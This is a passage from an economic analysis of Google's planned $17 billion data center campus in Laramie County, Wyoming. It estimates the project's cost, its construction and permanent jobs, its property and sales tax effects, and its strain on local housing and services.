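In that case it leaves out most of the servers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data center costs $50–60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products. Google designs its own AI chips and probably pays less, but filling this campus with servers would still cost tens of billions of dollars. Earlier reports put the whole campus at roughly $50 billion, a reasonable price for the buildings and many of their servers. The two totals may therefore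 describe much the same campus, with the earlier one including more of the servers.

Alternatively, the $17 billion could cover everything, including servers, but only for a first phase. MATR's summary calls the $17 billion the "full" build-out, which is evidence against this. Ehsan describes the sum as a long-term investment. If Google spent it evenly over the five years to 2031, the county planning director's completion date, it would spend about $3.4 billion a year.

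### How large the project is for Alphabet

Google's parent company, Alphabet, spends about $17 billion a month on capital projects. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports capital spending of $35.7 billion, $44.9 billion and $51.4 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. Alphabet needs to spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter to reach its latest guidance of $195–205 billion for the year. An average of $3.4 billion a year in Wyoming would be less than 2 percent of the 2026 total.

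Alphabet can easily afford the campus, but it no longer pays for its whole building program from current income. Capital spending in the third quarter equaled 121 percent of the cash from its operations, and the company sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares. It has told investors to expect "a significant increase" in capital spending in 2027, according to measuredai. If lenders or shareholders became less willing to provide money, Alphabet would have to slow some projects, and one without a public completion date would be easy to delay.

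The fuel-cell contract makes that less likely in Cheyenne. Ehsan describes it as "take-or-pay", so Google must pay AEP for 20 years of power whether or not it uses any. Google bought 702 MW on those terms, which gives it a strong reason to finish at least enough of the campus to use that power.

### Construction jobs

Construction alone should fulfill Google's promise of "thousands of jobs". The county memorandum that measuredai examined puts the peak workforce for Google's buildings at 2,500, half of the 5,000 in Crusoe's plan. Tallgrass expects construction of its power plants to peak at 2,740 workers in early 2028. If both sites peaked together, about 5,240 people would be working there. The date of the data center's peak isn't public, so the two peaks may not coincide and the combined workforce may never get that high.

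Google cut the built area by only 23 percent, so a smaller campus can't explain all of the drop from 5,000 to 2,500 workers. Google may plan to build more slowly, putting up one building after another. That would give local workers steadier jobs and bring in fewer outside workers at any one time. Or it may have more equipment assembled in factories, which would move some of the work out of the county.

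A peak is also different from a total. Economists often count job-years, with one job-year being one person working for one year. Crews averaging 1,500 people for four years would add up to 6,000 job-years, even if no more than 2,500 people were ever on site at once. Totals in company announcements are hard to compare without a stated unit. BriefGlance's *Wyoming's Data Gamble*, for instance, reports a University of Wyoming forecast of nearly 8,000 direct construction jobs at another self-powered data center in the state, which could mean 8,000 people, or 2,000 people working for four years.

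### Permanent jobs

Google does not appear to have published a figure for permanent jobs. The best available estimate comes from Matt Field of Crusoe, the previous developer, who said the data center would have about 400 permanent jobs, from janitors to engineers, according to Inside Climate News. That estimate was for five buildings, so four would have about 320 jobs at the same staffing per building.

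Meta's data center in Cheyenne supports the higher number. It covers 715,000 square feet, almost exactly the size of one of Google's buildings, and Meta said it would support about 100 operational jobs, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Meta (Facebook) Formally Announces Massive $800M Data Center In Cheyenne* (2024). Four such buildings would have about 400. The Missouri Governor's Office gives a vaguer but consistent estimate for Google's $15 billion project in Montgomery County, Missouri, promising thousands of construction jobs and "hundreds" of long-term ones.

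| Project | Stated investment | Permanent jobs | Investment per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, at Crusoe's 400 jobs | $17 billion | 400 | $42.5 million |
| Google, scaled to four buildings | $17 billion | 320 | $53 million |
| Related Digital, first phase | $1.2 billion | 40 | $30 million |
| Meta | $800 million | 100 | $8 million |

Meta's ratio looks much better partly because its building will use far less power than each of Google's, which means less spending on equipment. Fitting more megawatts into the same floor space makes a building much more expensive but adds few staff. The power plants next door will add some permanent jobs, probably dozens, since modern gas plants run with small crews.

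A high investment per job doesn't in itself harm the county, because the money isn't the county's. But the size of the announced investment is no reason to expect a large employer. In Laramie County, which has about 100,000 residents, 400 jobs would be a little under 1 percent of employment.

### Jobs at other businesses

Supporters of data centers also count jobs elsewhere in the local economy. Indirect jobs are at suppliers, such as the firm that repairs the air conditioning. Induced jobs exist because workers at the data center and its suppliers spend their wages locally.

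Microsoft (2026) estimates that each operations job at its Cheyenne data centers creates 4.4 more in local businesses through 2028. The Missouri Governor's Office puts the figure for Google's data centers at nearly nine. With 400 permanent jobs in Wyoming, the first estimate would mean about 1,760 additional jobs and the second about 3,600. The Missouri figure may be higher partly because it includes "specialized construction" jobs, which last only as long as Google keeps building or refitting.

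Estimates like these usually come from input-output models. The analyst starts with what a company spends, estimates how much goes to local firms, then follows those firms' purchases and their workers' wages through further rounds of spending. Analysts normally assume that the extra workers would otherwise have been idle. In a small county with several data centers under construction, an electrician who joins one project has often left another, so the method tends to overstate the gain.

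Microsoft's own totals also show that much of the money leaves the area. The company estimates that its construction in Cheyenne since 2019 has generated $1.4 billion of economic activity there, with 3,900 local jobs and $300 million in labor income, so workers earned about 21 cents of each dollar. In operations, workers earned about 18 cents of each dollar, or $285 million out of $1.6 billion.

The most thorough public study comes from Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. In December 2024 the state legislature's audit commission estimated that the industry supported 74,000 jobs there and found that most of the benefit came from construction. It also found that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center employed about 50 people. At that rate Google's four buildings would employ about 570, somewhat more than Crusoe's figure, though larger buildings usually need fewer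 people per square foot.

Virginia's total is also a model's estimate, and the state has had years of nearly continuous building. Cheyenne could see something similar while Microsoft, Google and others keep expanding, but the construction jobs would end when the building stopped. A better test of the lasting effect would be to compare employment in counties that got a data center with employment in similar counties that didn't.

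### Property tax

Wyoming has no personal or corporate income tax, so it doesn't directly tax Google's profits or its workers' wages, which makes property tax more important. Google doesn't say what period its estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars for the county and its school district covers, but the amount is believable.

The state taxes most business property on 9.5 percent of its market value, and industrial property on 11.5 percent. Local levies are set in mills, or dollars per $1,000 of that taxable value. The table assumes the lower rate, a total levy of 67 mills and property worth the full $17 billion.

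| Who levies the tax | Mills | First-year revenue |
|---|---|---|
| State and local school levies | 43 | $69 million |
| County government | 12 | $19 million |
| Community college, fire district and others | 12 | $19 million |
| Total | 67 | $108 million |

The taxable value will rise as Google completes each building, then fall as the equipment ages. Even if it averaged half of the $17 billion over 20 years, the tax would total about $1.1 billion. Google's estimate of "hundreds of millions" could therefore be cautious, or cover a shorter period.

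The school district will keep less of this money than the announcement suggests. Wyoming guarantees each district a budget set by formula. Local property tax counts toward that budget and the state pays the rest, so a district that collects more gets less state aid. If a district collects more than its guarantee, the state takes most of the excess. Google's school taxes would help pay for education across Wyoming without giving Cheyenne's schools a windfall. The county government's $19 million a year would be new money to spend locally.

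Servers could raise the total considerably, because Wyoming taxes business equipment as well as buildings. Related Digital projects that its $1.2 billion first phase will generate more than $250 million in tax revenue for Cheyenne and the state over 15 years. That is over twice what the rates above would produce on the building alone, so the projection probably includes tax on its tenant's servers, sales taxes or both. Scaling the projection by computing capacity would imply more than $4 billion from Google's campus. A developer's forecast should be discounted somewhat, but this one suggests that the value of the servers will matter as much to the county as the $17 billion.

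### The sales-tax exemption

Wyoming exempts the most expensive equipment in a data center from sales tax. In 2025, an operator qualified by investing at least $5 million in a data center and buying at least $2 million of computer equipment in a year. Above $50 million, the exemption also covered backup power and specialized cooling equipment. Google would pass both thresholds with its first building.

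Sales tax in Laramie County has recently been about 6 percent, so the state and local governments would give up about $600 million in tax on every $10 billion of exempt servers. The same servers would bring in about $64 million in property tax in their first year. If their taxable value fell to nothing in equal steps over five years, the property tax would total about $190 million. Google would then replace the servers, again without paying sales tax.

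The exemption may not lose Wyoming money. Most states offer something similar, and if Google would have built elsewhere without it, the state has given up tax it would never have collected. But Google had other reasons to choose this site, including the gas pipeline, existing permits and a partner with carbon dioxide wells. If it would have come anyway, the exemption could have cost the state a great deal of revenue. Good Jobs First, a group critical of corporate subsidies, reported in 2025 that at least ten states were each losing more than $100 million a year to data center exemptions.

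Building materials such as concrete and steel remain taxable, so construction should bring in sales tax before much property tax arrives. The University of Wyoming forecast reported in BriefGlance put state tax revenue from the other self-powered data center at more than $184 million during construction and $53 million a year afterwards. That project's size and equipment may differ from Google's, so these figures show only that revenue on this scale is plausible in Wyoming.

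### Grants, siting payments and rent

Google's promised grants are likely to be small compared with its taxes. Udinmwen describes them as grants for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The complaint that the promises are vague is fair, because Google has been much more specific elsewhere. In Missouri, it named the training center it would support and said the center would be able to train more than 2,300 construction workers. A similar commitment in Cheyenne would be most useful before construction peaks in 2028, while local people can still qualify for the work.

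Wyoming also has an Industrial Siting Council, which reviews very large projects and can award "impact assistance" to the communities they affect. The money comes from state sales and use tax, so any award would be a transfer from the state rather than an extra payment by Google. It is unclear whether Laramie County will receive any for this campus.

The proposed lease of state land would also bring in rent. Wyoming manages such land mainly to earn money for public schools. But the public would lose access to the leased land.

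### Housing, roads and services

The drawbacks for the county will come early, when thousands of workers arrive. In October 2026 the county began requiring temporary housing for construction workers so that they wouldn't strain an already low housing supply (Tolman, 2026, *Industrial development boom drives Laramie County’s new workforce housing requirement*). If half of the 5,240 workers at a combined peak came from outside the area, they would need about 2,600 beds. In a county this size, that many newcomers looking for apartments at once could raise rents quickly.

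Temporary housing should protect tenants, and it avoids the need for permanent homes that could stand empty after 2031. But workers who live and eat in a camp spend less at local businesses. Hiring people who already live nearby would avoid this problem, and some of the pipefitters who came home to work on Meta's data center could move on to Google's.

Other projects will compete for the same workers and lodging. Microsoft's 3,200-acre expansion in Cheyenne will need thousands of skilled tradespeople, according to Blackridge Research. Competition should raise wages for electricians and pipefitters. But home builders need those trades too, so a data center boom could slow construction of the housing the county lacks.

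Traffic is a smaller problem, though people living near the site will notice it. At a combined peak in the workforce, with three workers to every two cars, about 3,500 cars would drive to the site each morning, in addition to trucks. The sheriff, ambulance crews and rural firefighters would have more people to serve, and the gas plants and large batteries would need special emergency planning.

Most of the property tax will arrive too late to pay for the extra deputies and road repairs. Wyoming values property on 1 January and collects the tax months later, so a building that Google finishes in 2028 won't bring in a full year's tax until late 2029 or 2030. Sales tax on materials will help in the meantime, as would impact assistance if the council awarded it. The county would have to cover any remaining cost from its existing budget or ask Google and Tallgrass to pay in advance.
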